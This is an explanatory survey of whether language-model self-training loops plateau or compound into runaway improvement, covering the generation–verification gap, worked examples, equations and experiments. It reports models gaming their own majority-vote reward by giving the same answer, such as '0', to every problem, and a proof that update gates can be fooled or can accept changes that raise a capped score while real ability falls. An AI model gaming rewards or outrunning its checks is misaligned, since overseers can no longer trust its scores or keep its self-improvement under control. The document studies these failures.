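# Whether self-training loops limited by the generation–verification gap plateau or compound into runaway improvement

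## Self-training loops and the generation–verification gap

In a self-training loop, a large language model learns from text it wrote itself. The model answers a set of problems, a judge scores the answers, and developers train the model on those that scored well, then repeat the cycle. The gains might soon run out, or they might compound into runaway improvement. The outcome matters for forecasting and safety. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, wants to know whether to expect progress to accelerate when it has already been rapid for five years. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by the AI company Anthropic, warns that AI able to build its own successors might raise the risk of humans losing control.

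### The steps of the loop

In one round of a self-training loop on mathematics problems, the model first acts as the generator and writes several answers to each problem. It picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so the answers vary in quality. A verifier then scores every answer. The verifier may be the same model, asked whether a solution is correct, or it may be another model, a program or a person. The developers either discard the answers that score below some threshold or keep them all and give the better-scored ones more weight. They then fine-tune the model, adjusting its parameters so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable. The next round starts when the fine-tuned model tries the problems again.

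In *STaR* (2022), an early example, a model wrote out step-by-step reasoning for each problem and trained on the reasoning that ended in the correct answer. When the model failed, the researchers showed it the correct answer, had it write reasoning to fit, and added that to the training set. The method needed a model that already did better than chance. The loop could not get started with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, even on arithmetic.

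*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) points out that STaR filters against known answers, so somebody has to supply an answer key. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) did not use an answer key for scoring. Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, graded its own responses, and over three rounds it improved at both following instructions and grading. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, the model writes the problems, and a code interpreter (a program that runs other programs) supplies the answers.

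These designs differ in where the scores come from. In a closed loop, such as the self-rewarding scheme, the model being trained produces every score. STaR and the interpreter-based loop rely on external verification, in which the scores come from anything other than that model, such as an answer key, program execution, a proof checker, an experiment, or a person.

### Why judging can be easier than producing

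A closed loop can look like a trick. If the model can tell which answers are right, why did it write the wrong ones?

The standard reply uses Sudoku as an example. Filling in the grid takes a long search through candidate digits, while checking a filled grid takes one pass along each row, column and box. More generally, computer scientists have fast methods for checking proposed solutions to a large class of problems, and most believe that no equally fast methods exist for finding solutions.

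Verification is not always easier than generation. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Some tasks are harder to verify than to do: anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population takes years. Wei also observes that preparation can make verification easier: a competition problem becomes trivial to mark once somebody has written the answer key, and a program becomes quick to check once somebody has written good tests. Writing the key or the tests is still part of the work of verification.

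The gap between generation and verification can be extreme in software. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stops. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a related limit for self-improvement, in a model where agents are programs and a gate accepts or rejects each proposed update. If proposals may refer to themselves, no gate that always finishes can both reject every non-improvement and accept every improvement. This result concerns the fully general case. If the running time of each evaluation and the number of proposals are capped, exhaustive checking works again, but it guarantees improvement only on the capped test.

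Even where checking is easier in principle, a particular model may not be able to do it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mind the Gap* with 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles. The three smaller models in Alibaba's Qwen-2 family gained essentially nothing from checking their own answers. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, solved 8.8% of the puzzles without checking, and about 26% of the answers that passed its own check were right. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models' training text contained plenty of mathematics marking and very little sudoku marking, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it.

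They found almost no benefit on trivia at any model size. The 72-billion-parameter model answered 41% of the questions correctly, and filtering its answers by its own judgement added less than a third of a percentage point. They reason that a model that lacks a fact has nothing to check its answer against.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, complicate that reasoning. They taught invented facts to eight open models and found that the models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. With too little exposure to a fact, a model could do neither. With more, it could recognise the fact but not recall it, and with enough, it could do both. The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. Davidson and colleagues mostly asked models to accept a true statement and reject a plausible false one supplied from outside, whereas Song and colleagues asked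 each model to judge its own answers. In a closed loop, the wrong answers a model judges are ones it assigned enough probability to generate, and those are presumably the hardest for it to reject.

Davidson and colleagues also warn against treating the generation–verification gap as a single thing. They distinguish factual gaps, computational gaps such as sudoku, and aesthetic gaps, where a reader can recognise fine prose without being able to write it. Only the factual and computational gaps have a ground truth to measure against.

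### The definition

Song and colleagues turned the intuition into a formula. Let *f* be the generator and *g* the verifier, and let J(*f*) be the average true quality of the generator's answers. If a right answer counts 1 and a wrong one 0, J(*f*) is simply accuracy. The verifier gives each answer a score, u_g, and a function *w* turns the score into a weight. In plain filtering the weight is 1 for an answer that reaches the threshold and 0 for any other. Multiply the probability of each answer by its weight, rescale so that the probabilities for each problem again sum to one, and the result is the reweighted generator, f[w(u_g)]. The generation–verification gap is the difference in quality between the two:

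gap(f, g) = J(f[w(u_g)]) − J(f)

The gap is the rise in average answer quality from favoring the answers the verifier rates higher, before any retraining. In a closed loop, *f* and *g* are the same model. Since J measures true quality, researchers can compute the gap only on problems whose correct answers they have, even though the loop may run without those answers.

A model that is already right 99% of the time can have a gap of at most one point, however good its judgement. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the room left for improvement on that problem and then averages over problems *x*:

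relative gap = average over x of [J_x(f[w(u_g)]) − J_x(f)] / [U_max − J_x(f)]

Here J_x is the average quality of answers to problem *x*, and U_max is the best possible score.

One round of the loop improves the model under three conditions. First, the generations must vary in quality, because reweighting identical answers changes nothing. Second, the verification must be informative, meaning that better answers tend to receive more weight. This condition often fails. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Song and colleagues found gaps of zero or below for the smallest models with nearly every verification method, even though those models solved a fair share of the problems. Third, the retraining must be faithful, meaning that the new model performs about as well as the reweighted old one. Under these conditions, the model improves in a round by at least the gap minus the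 retraining error.

The gap is measured before retraining because comparing accuracy before and after would also capture other effects of fine-tuning. In one of the experiments, two mid-sized models came out of the first round more accurate than the filtered answers they had trained on. Song and colleagues traced the extra gain to formatting, as the models had learned to put the final answer where the marking script searched for it.

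### One round in numbers

Suppose a model answers problems correctly 40% of the time, and its verifier accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 32 of the 40 right ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones, so 64% of the accepted answers are right. The gap is the difference between 64% and 40%, or 24 points. If all the problems are equally hard, the relative gap is 24 out of a possible 60, or 0.4. If retraining faithfully reproduces the accuracy of the accepted answers, the next version of the model starts at 64%. Its gain in the following round depends on how its ability to judge answers has changed.

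Filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by the ratio of the rates at which the verifier accepts right and wrong answers. Here the odds start at 40 to 60, or 2 to 3, and the ratio is 80/30, so the odds after filtering are 16 to 9. If the verifier accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the ratio is one and the gap is zero.

A verifier's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value in the loop. The verifier above judges 74 of the 100 answers correctly. A much stricter one, which accepts 20% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, judges only about 67 correctly, but 87% of the answers it accepts are right, for a gap of 47 points. However, it leaves only about nine answers in a hundred to train on.

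This arithmetic assumes that the model is right 40% of the time on each problem. If the model instead always solved 40% of the problems and never solved the rest, the verifier would still pass a set of answers that is 64% right. But the answers to each problem would be all right or all wrong, so reweighting them could not improve accuracy, and the gap as defined above would be zero. The accepted set would be more accurate only because it contained a larger share of problems the model could already solve.

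### Two quantities called "the gap"

The two imaginary models differ in pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. With ten independent samples, pass@10 is above 99% for the model that is right 40% of the time on every problem, but still 40% for the model that always succeeds on some problems and never on the others. Sampling headroom is pass@k minus the accuracy of a single answer. It measures the improvement from using an oracle, a verifier that is always right, to pick a correct answer whenever the samples include one.

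*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses "gap" to mean pass@k minus the accuracy that a verifier actually achieves, which is the part of the headroom the verifier fails to recover. A large gap in this sense is bad for the loop, unlike a large gap in Song and colleagues' sense, which is good for it.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report the figures needed to compute both. They drew 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, and compared ways of choosing one answer. Their method, Weaver, combines the judgments of 33 other models, weighting each model by its estimated reliability. The accuracies below are their averages over the four tests, and the other two columns are calculated by subtraction.

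| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy (%) | Gain over a single sample (points) | Headroom left unrecovered (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 68.4 | 0 | 23.5 |
| Self-verification | 66.9 | −1.5 | 25.0 |
| Majority vote | 72.2 | 3.8 | 19.7 |
| Weaver | 87.7 | 19.3 | 4.2 |
| Oracle (pass@100) | 91.9 | 23.5 | 0 |

Self-verification has the largest "gap" in the table if the word means unrecovered headroom. It also makes the answers slightly worse than no selection at all, so a loop built on it would have nothing to learn from. (Picking one best answer is not quite the same operation as filtering a batch, but the gain column measures the same kind of thing as Song and colleagues' gap.)

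The two quantities always add up to the sampling headroom, but increasing the unrecovered part does not help the loop. Suppose a new model writes more varied answers, so that pass@100 rises by five points, while the verifier chooses answers no better than before. The unrecovered headroom grows by five points, but the training data does not improve. Developers can use headroom to estimate what a better verifier could add, but the loop depends on what the current verifier adds.

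Pass@k also overstates models' ability on some tests. Three of the four tests in the table are multiple-choice in their standard form, and a hundred random guesses among four options will almost surely include the right answer. Some of the 91.9% therefore comes from lucky guesses, which a verifier should not be designed to select.

On hard problems, even a perfect verifier may add little. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on problems from HMMT, a demanding student mathematics contest. For 57% of the problems, no sampled answer was correct. The selection method passed over a correct answer on only 1.1%, so a perfect verifier would have added about one percentage point. For code, *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) divides selection failures into two kinds. When a model writes its own tests, the tests may not distinguish right programs from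 wrong ones, or they may do so but the rule for combining their results may still choose badly. Only the second problem can be fixed without better tests.

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) builds on Song and colleagues' concept of the gap but measures it differently. It defines the gap as the model's average uncertainty about a single answer minus its uncertainty about the answer picked from a batch. Measuring the gap this way requires no answer key, but a model can become more certain of a wrong answer.

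### Plateau, runaway and the three positions

A self-training loop has reached a plateau when further rounds bring no measurable gain. Runaway improvement is harder to define. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) objects that some definitions of recursive self-improvement would cover almost any technology, since most technologies help to improve themselves in some way. It instead uses self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. Runaway improvement in this sense is growth whose rate rises with capability while those inputs stay fixed.

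Many outcomes lie between a plateau and runaway improvement. A loop that gained the same amount every round, for example, would neither plateau nor run away. A loop that sped up only because its owners kept buying more computers would not count as self-sustaining.

One view is that the loop stops once the model has learned what its own judgement can teach it, which the experiments of Song and colleagues and the equations of Sun and colleagues support. A second view is that each new capability opens gaps in other domains, so improvement continues. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) lends this view some support within a single domain, because it alternated between improving a verifier of mathematical proofs and using that verifier to train the generator. The third view is that checks from outside the model set the limit. It draws on *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), which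 surveyed 1,250 papers and reports that demonstrated self-improvement is strongest where verification is strongest. The survey ranks formal checkers as the strongest form of verification and a model's opinion of itself as the weakest.

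## The case that the loop stops when verification is exhausted

Fine-tuning in a closed loop can carry the model's judgement over into its answers, but it cannot add any knowledge of right and wrong that the judgement lacked. The case for a plateau builds on this and has four premises:

1. One round raises accuracy by about the size of the generation–verification gap.
2. Each round uses up part of the gap, because the new model mostly writes answers that its verifier already accepts.
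3. Training the generator does not improve the verifier enough to restore the gap.
4. Nothing outside the loop improves the verifier.

If all four hold, the gains shrink from round to round and add up to a finite total. The loop ends when the verifier can no longer tell the model's good answers from its bad ones, though many of the answers may still be bad.

In a closed loop, by definition, nothing outside improves the verifier. The limit on a single round's gain follows from the definition of the gap, as long as the retrained model does no better than the answers it trained on. Song and colleagues allow that practice on easy problems might help with harder ones, which would push the gain above the gap, but they saw no sign of this in their runs. They have indirect evidence that the gap gets used up. When they paired a fixed verifier with stronger generators, the gap shrank, because stronger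 generators' mistakes are harder to catch. The most disputed of the four premises is the one about whether the verifier can keep pace with the generator.

### Random and systematic errors

Even a fixed verifier can improve a model a lot if it makes the right kind of errors. An example is the earlier model, which is right 40% of the time, paired with a verifier that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones.

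Suppose the verifier's errors are random and independent across rounds, so a wrong answer that passes one round has only a 30% chance of passing the next. Each round then multiplies the odds of a right answer by 80/30. Accuracy rises from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%, and continues towards 100%.

If the errors are instead systematic, the verifier always accepts the same 80% of right answers and the same 30% of wrong ones. Round one again produces 64%. But the new model writes only answers that the verifier accepts, so the gap is zero in round two and the loop stops at 64%.

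The two verifiers have the same error rate, and their results after one round are indistinguishable. The plateau therefore depends on systematic error, so a verifier's error rate alone cannot predict where the loop will stop.

Most real verifiers presumably make errors of both kinds, and the mixture can be worse than either. Suppose that 12 of the 60 wrong answers in every hundred always pass, while each of the other 48 passes one time in eight. The verifier still accepts 18 wrong answers in round one, and right answers pass 80% of the time, as in the random case. But because the 12 persistent errors always pass, they gain on the right answers each round and eventually outnumber them.

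| Round | Accuracy with random errors (%) | With systematic errors (%) | With the mixture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 83 | 64 | 67 |
| 3 | 93 | 64 | 63 |
| 4 | 97 | 64 | 58 |
| 8 | over 99 | 64 | 36 |

With the mixture, accuracy peaks in round two and falls below its starting level by round eight. Retraining removes the errors that the verifier sometimes catches and concentrates the ones it never catches.

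Running the verifier several times on each answer also corrects its random errors, and takes less compute than further rounds of training. If the verifier checks each answer 16 times and an answer must be approved at least 10 times to pass, then 97% of right answers pass and fewer than 1% of wrong ones do. A single round of training then raises the model's accuracy from 40% to about 99%. With enough repeated checks, only the verifier's systematic errors remain.

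Evidence from real models suggests that most verification errors are systematic, meaning that a model tends to repeat them when it checks the same solution again. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, mark solutions to 60 mathematics problems. With one of their prompts, a single verdict was right 88.9% of the time and the majority of three verdicts 88.3%. If the errors had been independent and equally likely on every solution, the majority would have been right about 97% of the time. Sixty problems is a small sample, but across all four prompts, the majority improved on the single verdict by about one percentage point at most.

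### The gap over several rounds

Song and colleagues ran the original experiment on repeated rounds of self-training. They had four Qwen-1.5 models, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, reason about their own answers to GSM8K and label each answer correct or incorrect. They then fine-tuned each model on the answers it had accepted and repeated the process. The generation–verification gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds.

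The gap shrank at about the same rate at every model size. If more capable models were better at renewing their own gap, the 72-billion-parameter model should have kept improving for longer than the 7-billion-parameter model, but it did not. The pattern held on MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

The gap can shrink because the model is running out of wrong answers to remove, as in the random version of the example, where it falls from 24 points to 19, 10 and 4. A vanishing gap therefore does not prove that the verifier is exhausted. A second measurement does point to the verifier. Song and colleagues tracked pass@k for the 7-billion-parameter model and found that it rose over the rounds when *k* was small but fell when *k* was large. The model had become more reliable on a typical try, but it could no longer solve some problems that it had once solved when given many tries. They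 suspect that the verifier failed to recognise rare correct answers, so that training removed them and the model settled on wrong ones. This resembles the mixed case above, where persistent errors crowd out right answers.

The form of verification also mattered. When the 7-billion-parameter model scored an answer by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", without reasoning first, the gap disappeared after one round. Song and colleagues found that this method pushes accuracy on individual questions to an extreme in one step, whereas verification with reasoning slightly improves accuracy on most questions.

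These models are old by current standards, and the experiment used base versions, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The verifier also gave only one verdict per answer. The speed of the plateau may therefore be a poor guide to how newer models would behave.

### Equations for the slowdown

Sun and colleagues describe the approach to a plateau with a pair of differential equations for the two uncertainties that make up their version of the gap: U_s for a single answer (the solver) and U_v for the answer picked from a batch (the verifier). Lower values are better. Both fall during training, driven by a quantity E that grows with the gap between them:

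dU_s/dt = −αE

dU_v/dt = −βE

Here *t* counts passes of training, and α and β set how strongly the gap improves the solver and the verifier. Write G for the gap, U_s − U_v. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

dG/dt = −(α − β)E

Sun and colleagues approximate E by a straight line, E = kG − b. The constant *b* allows the loop to stall before the gap has closed completely. Setting it to zero keeps the algebra short, and the solution is then

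G(t) = G₀ e^(−k(α−β)t)

where G₀ is the initial gap. If α is greater than β, the gap shrinks by the same fraction in every pass and the solver approaches a limit. For each unit by which the gap closes, the solver improves by α/(α − β) units, so over the whole run it gains

total gain = αG₀/(α − β)

If the verifier does not improve (β = 0), the solver's total gain equals the initial gap. The total gain is twice the initial gap at β = 0.5α and ten times at β = 0.9α, and it grows without bound as β approaches α. When β equals α, the gap stays constant and the solver improves at a steady rate. If β were larger than α, the gap would widen and improvement would accelerate.

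The equations allow for a plateau, steady progress or runaway improvement, depending on the relation between α and β. Sun and colleagues assume that α is greater than β, which builds a plateau into their model. The model's exponential approach to a limit is therefore not independent evidence for one.

Their experiments do show that the assumption was reasonable for the models they tested. Over ten passes of self-training on mathematics problems, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini became less uncertain in both roles, and the gap narrowed, as it should when α is greater than β. Exponential curves fitted the measurements well (R² above 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect fit), but many other curves that flatten out would fit ten points about as well. The predicted total gain is also very sensitive to β when β is close to α. Going from β = 0.9α to β = 0.95α doubles it, from ten times the initial gap to twenty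 times, so a small error in estimating β could produce a large error in the predicted ceiling.

Sun and colleagues also compared three versions of a one-billion-parameter model at different stages of ordinary training. The fitted value of α was 146 for the least-trained version and 16 for the fully trained version, whose training included reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs). The fully trained model had much less left to gain from judging itself, so it is risky to extrapolate from models early in training to fully trained ones.

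U is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to what it wrote, so it cannot fall below zero, and "no limit" can only describe the equations. A fall in U also doesn't guarantee more correct answers, although accuracy did rise in these runs. Phi-4-mini went from 30% to 45% on the MATH problems it trained on.

### Closed loops compared with an oracle

To measure how much a loop loses by relying on its own verdicts, one can run it again with an oracle and compare the results. Qi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, did this with knights-and-knaves puzzles. Each puzzle describes a group of people, each of whom either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who is who from their statements. Every puzzle has one solution, and adding people makes it harder.

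In the basic closed loop, the model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each one 16 times. A solution counted as good if at least 60% of the verdicts were favorable and as bad if at least 60% were unfavorable. The researchers trained the model on pairs of good and bad solutions, raising the probability of the good one relative to the bad one. In the oracle runs, they used the known solution to label solutions good or bad. Unless stated otherwise, they trained the model on puzzles with two or three people and tested it on puzzles with two to eight.

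Gemma 3 4B solved 31.0% of the test puzzles before training. Each row of the table compares a fully closed loop with one that used the oracle only in its last stage.

| Training of Gemma 3 4B | Closed loop (%) | Oracle in the last stage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Two rounds | 43.3 | 53.2 |
| Three rounds | 44.1 | 52.6 |
| Two stages, the second on puzzles with four or five people | 44.8 | 53.3 |

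The closed loop's gains shrank quickly, from 9.7 points in the first round to 2.6 in the second and 0.8 in the third. The last gain may be noise, because the third-round score of 44.1% is the best of four settings that Qi and colleagues tried, and the other three all scored below the second round's 43.3%.

Qi and colleagues put the shortfall against the oracle at 8 to 13 points. The upper figure comes from comparing a single closed round with a two-stage run that ended with the oracle. The table compares matching runs, which gives a shortfall of 6 to 10 points.

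The order of the stages also mattered. A closed stage followed by an oracle stage reached 53.3%, as high as two oracle stages. When the oracle stage came first, it reached 46.6%, and the closed stage that followed added at most 1.4 points and lowered the result at two of the four settings. As the plateau argument predicts, self-verification was an adequate substitute for the oracle early on, when the model's mistakes were easy to catch, but it helped little once the oracle had removed those mistakes.

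The model's successes also came from solutions it could already find. Over three closed rounds, its single-try accuracy rose by 13 points, while the share of puzzles it could solve in 32 tries rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. When the loop flattened, that share was still nearly 35 points above single-try accuracy. Part of this gap is due to lucky guesses, because a puzzle with three people has only eight possible answers. Still, it is hard to explain the plateau by a shortage of good solutions, since the model was producing some that the verifier failed to pick out.

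The closed loop did better on harder puzzles than a strict reading of the argument might suggest. After one closed round on puzzles with two or three people, the model's score on puzzles with six to eight rose from 10.3% to 17.5%, compared with only 21.4% after the oracle round. What the model learned from judging easy puzzles carried over to hard ones. Further closed rounds never raised the score above 21%, but adding an oracle round after the first closed one raised it to 30.2%.

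Larger models came closer to the oracle result. Gemma 3 12B rose from 47.5% to 52.8% in a closed loop, which was within the noise of the 53.6% it reached with an oracle. It used a more elaborate procedure in which the verifier criticizes a solution, the generator revises it, and training uses the pairs where a rejected solution became an accepted one. With the best closed-loop method after one round of training, Gemma recovered 13% of the oracle's gain at 1 billion parameters, 72% at 4 billion and 87% at 12 billion.

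This trend is the study's strongest evidence against an early plateau, but it has two weaknesses. First, the 12-billion-parameter model had to match only a six-point gain from a single oracle round. Qi and colleagues did not report a second round for that model, although a second round had lifted the smaller model from 46.6% to 53.3%. Second, the trend may not extend beyond Gemma. Qwen2.5-7B, which lies between the two larger Gemma models in size, went from 17.3% to 19.4% in a closed loop and to 30.6% with the oracle, so the closed loop recovered only 16% of the oracle's gain.

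The revision procedure can also make right solutions wrong when the verifier is weak. In a sample of 100 solutions by the 4-billion-parameter model, one step of revision turned 27 wrong solutions into right ones and 12 right ones into wrong ones. For the smallest model, the harmful changes were nearly as common as the helpful ones.

Gains were smaller outside the puzzles. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on OpenThoughts3, a collection of mathematics and science questions that includes proofs and other answers no simple program can check. The model improved from 75.8% to 77.4% on a standard sample of MATH problems and from 84.5% to 87.4% on word problems about tables, but did not improve on GSM8K. Doubling the training data from 20,000 to 40,000 pairs added little and slightly lowered scores on two of the tests. Qi and colleagues think the verifier could not tell plausible but flawed reasoning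 from sound reasoning on such open-ended questions. Without an answer key for the collection, they could not rule out a mismatch between the training questions and the tests.

### Collapse under majority voting

A loop can also make the model worse, as in the mixed example. The clearest cases come from loops that use majority voting as the verifier. The model answers a problem many times, and the loop treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every attempt that agrees with it, without any outside judge.

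Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, taking the majority of 32 answers. On two of three training sets, the model did about as well as one trained with the correct answers, and at its peak it had roughly doubled its original accuracy on contest problems not used in training. On the third set, DAPO, a set of about 17,000 difficult problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the model trained with correct answers continued to improve.

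The model's self-assigned reward jumped at the point of collapse. Shafayat and colleagues found that the outputs were nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Giving one answer to everything guarantees perfect agreement, so it earns the highest possible reward.

Other studies have found the same failure. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small Qwen model trained on science questions ended up answering "0" both to a question about a sugar solution and to one about the top speed of a wheel, even though its working contained the correct result each time. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports a model that reasoned correctly and then answered "0". In that study, all three self-rewarding baselines collapsed on two sets of mathematics problems. Training was stable when the answers to a rephrased version of each question supplied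 the labels for the original and vice versa, but simply adding the rephrased questions to the training data did not fix the problem.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that when a model trains on a single problem with majority voting, the probability of its most likely answer approaches one, whether or not that answer is correct. This would produce a plateau, with the model always giving the answer to each problem that was most likely at the start. Shafayat and colleagues saw something close to this when they trained on just the 30 problems of one contest. Accuracy rose and then stayed level. Once all the attempts at a problem agree, they earn the same reward, and the model has nothing further to learn from them. Shafayat and colleagues conjecture that a large training set keeps supplying new disagreements, so training continues to push the model towards agreement until it learns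 to give the same answer to every problem.

They tested three remedies on DAPO. Stopping early prevented the collapse, and known answers to 1% of the problems, a small amount of external verification, were enough to find the right moment to stop. Training on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse and let the model improve over three passes through the data. The third remedy was to take the majority votes once, from the original model, and never update them. This made training stable, and the model did about as well as the one that kept renewing its votes. In this experiment, an evolving verifier had no clear advantage over a frozen one, as one would expect from the plateau argument.

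The early success is harder to explain this way. If training only locks in the model's most common answer to each problem, the model should never do better than its initial majority vote. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point to an earlier experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B did. Its majority vote was right on 66.4% of a set of MATH problems before it trained on its own votes, and on 85.2% afterwards. Even its single answers were then right more often, on average, than the original majority vote.

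Their explanation is that training on one problem also affects the answers to others, because each training step sums the adjustments computed from a whole batch and applies the total to parameters that all problems share. In the models they measured, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in its answer. Wrong votes on different problems largely cancel if they push the parameters in unrelated directions, while right votes share a direction and add up.

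Wilson and colleagues tested this by comparing the direction of the training step under majority votes with its direction under correct labels, using the same answers. On five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the two directions agreed as closely as those of two steps based on correct labels for different problems. They then corrupted the correct labels. Flipping up to 30% of them at random left the direction intact, but flipping the same share by a common rule destroyed it. The rule marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right.

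The mathematics makes the contrast exact. Let ε be the share of problems with wrong labels. Let s_e and s_g be the typical sizes of the adjustments due to label errors and to correct labels, and ρ_e and ρ_g the degrees to which each kind of adjustment lines up across problems. In a large batch, the sideways part of the step, relative to the step under correct labels, approaches

ε × (s_e/s_g) × √(ρ_e/ρ_g)

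If the errors have no common direction, ρ_e is zero, so the whole expression is zero regardless of how many labels are wrong. The deviation remains at any batch size if the errors do share a direction.

This changes which errors count as "systematic" in the plateau argument. The worked example treats each problem separately, so an error that recurs on one problem is enough to stop progress there. In a real model, what the model learns from other problems can outweigh that error. Wilson and colleagues calculated that, on problems where the majority was wrong, a training step based on majority votes would still make the correct answer more likely in 82% of cases. The limit comes from errors that many problems share, such as a common misconception, a preference for long answers or, in an extreme case, answering "0" to everything.

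The result weakens the premise that a round can gain no more than the gap, and so weakens any attempt to predict the final plateau from the first round, but it doesn't show that the loop avoids a plateau. The agreement in direction holds at each step, but over a full run the model trained on correct labels still finished ahead. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to build up when a model returns to the same problems repeatedly, as it does in most closed loops.

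### What a proof can establish

The arguments so far concern what trained models tend to do, whereas *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves an impossibility result about any automated gate for updates. Given a gate that always reaches a decision, the proof constructs a candidate that the gate must misjudge. The candidate runs a copy of the gate on its own code, then fails its task if the gate accepts it and succeeds if the gate rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. A classical theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

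The problem remains even if the gate only has to pick one improvement from any list that contains one. The list can consist of copies of the current program plus a single candidate that fails if picked and succeeds if passed over. Randomizing the gate's decisions does not help either, because a gate that errs at most a third of the time on every input could be converted into an error-free one, which the proof has already ruled out. Keeping the gate's code secret may prevent an opponent from building that candidate, but it still exists.

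The theorem is weak support for a plateau. It rules out a guarantee that covers every possible proposal, but a gate without that guarantee might still correctly classify every update a real model ever proposes. A faulty gate also doesn't have to stop progress. For example, a gate that accepts everything never rejects an improvement, although it also accepts every change that makes the model worse.

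Capping the running time and the number of candidates defeats this construction because running the whole gate then takes more steps than any single candidate is allowed. A candidate that tries to run the gate inside itself runs out of time and scores zero, so it can no longer use the verdict against the gate. Developers can set the limits as high as they like, provided the gate can compute them in advance. All practical training loops limit both time and the number of proposals.

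But repeated updates can raise the bounded score, which counts only what a program does within the limits, while lowering the real one. The paper gives a construction that works for any even number of tasks. With ten tasks, the initial program can solve all of them but is too slow to meet the time limit on any, so its bounded score is zero. The first update makes the program fast on one task and breaks it on another, so the bounded score rises to one while the number of tasks it can solve without the time limit falls to nine. After five such updates, the bounded score is five, but the program can solve only five tasks. Each update raised the bounded score, so the gate correctly accepted it by that measure, and no update relied on deceiving the gate.

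A longer time limit would reveal the loss immediately, so the paper recommends periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger budget. Shafayat and colleagues detected their model's collapse in a similar way, using a small set of known answers that the model's own reward could not influence.

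## The case that each new capability opens new gaps

The plateau argument covers one domain at a time, but a language model trains on many, and what it learns in one might improve its judgement in another. Better judgement could reopen a gap that training had closed, or make a domain trainable where the model previously could not tell good answers from bad ones. People who hold this view reject the premise that training the generator does too little to improve the verifier, and they expect progress in one domain to restart a stalled loop in another.

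The hope has a precedent in games. In 2016, DeepMind trained its Go program, AlphaGo, by having it play slightly older versions of itself, so the positions it faced became harder as it improved. *Self play and autocurricula in the age of agents*, an article on the blog of the investor Amplify Partners, recounts this case and quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy asking why one language model can't set harder and harder problems for another. The rules of Go determine who won at any level of play, but training a language model outside games requires a way to score answers as well as a supply of problems.

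### Posing a puzzle before solving it

The clearest statement of this view comes from a 2025 exchange of comments in *faul_sname's Shortform*, a thread of short posts on the forum LessWrong. One side argues that models could keep extending their own understanding, and the other is sceptical.

The proponent grants that AI systems lack important abilities, above all to keep learning and to learn from few examples. But the proponent argues that much of the work of training a model relies on narrower skills, such as debugging training runs and building reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks with automatic scorers). An AI that mastered those skills could teach itself what it lacked, one subject at a time. The proponent compares this to the human computers of the seventeenth century, who calculated by hand what a better method could have done far more efficiently. The process would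 be wasteful, but AI labour is easy to multiply.

The sceptic doubts that anyone can build a good environment without knowing the domain. The proponent responds with the example of working through a textbook, where readers notice confusions they cannot yet resolve. Each confusion could become a training task, and practice on it would prepare the reader to understand more. The model therefore has to know enough to choose and word a puzzle, but does not yet have to be able to solve it. The proponent thinks this gap between posing a puzzle and solving it could keep extending what the model understands, "potentially indefinitely".

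The argument describes a cycle with four steps:

1. The model knows enough about a domain to pose a puzzle, along with a way to score answers to it.
2. The model cannot yet solve the puzzle reliably.
3. Practice teaches the model to solve it.
4. The new understanding lets the model pose puzzles that it could not have posed before.

Davidson and colleagues found something like this in-between stage for simple facts, which models could confirm before they could recall them. However, those facts were already in the models' training data. The cycle needs a similar stage for things that nobody has taught the model.

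The proponent calls the distance between posing and solving a generation–verification gap, but posing a question is a different skill from judging the answers. Anyone can ask whether a new drug prevents strokes, but the question becomes a training task only once something can score the answers. Some puzzles come with a solution. For example, a program can multiply two large primes and give the model the product to factor, and the program already has the answer however hard the factoring is. But the score comes from the program, so this is external verification rather than a closed loop.

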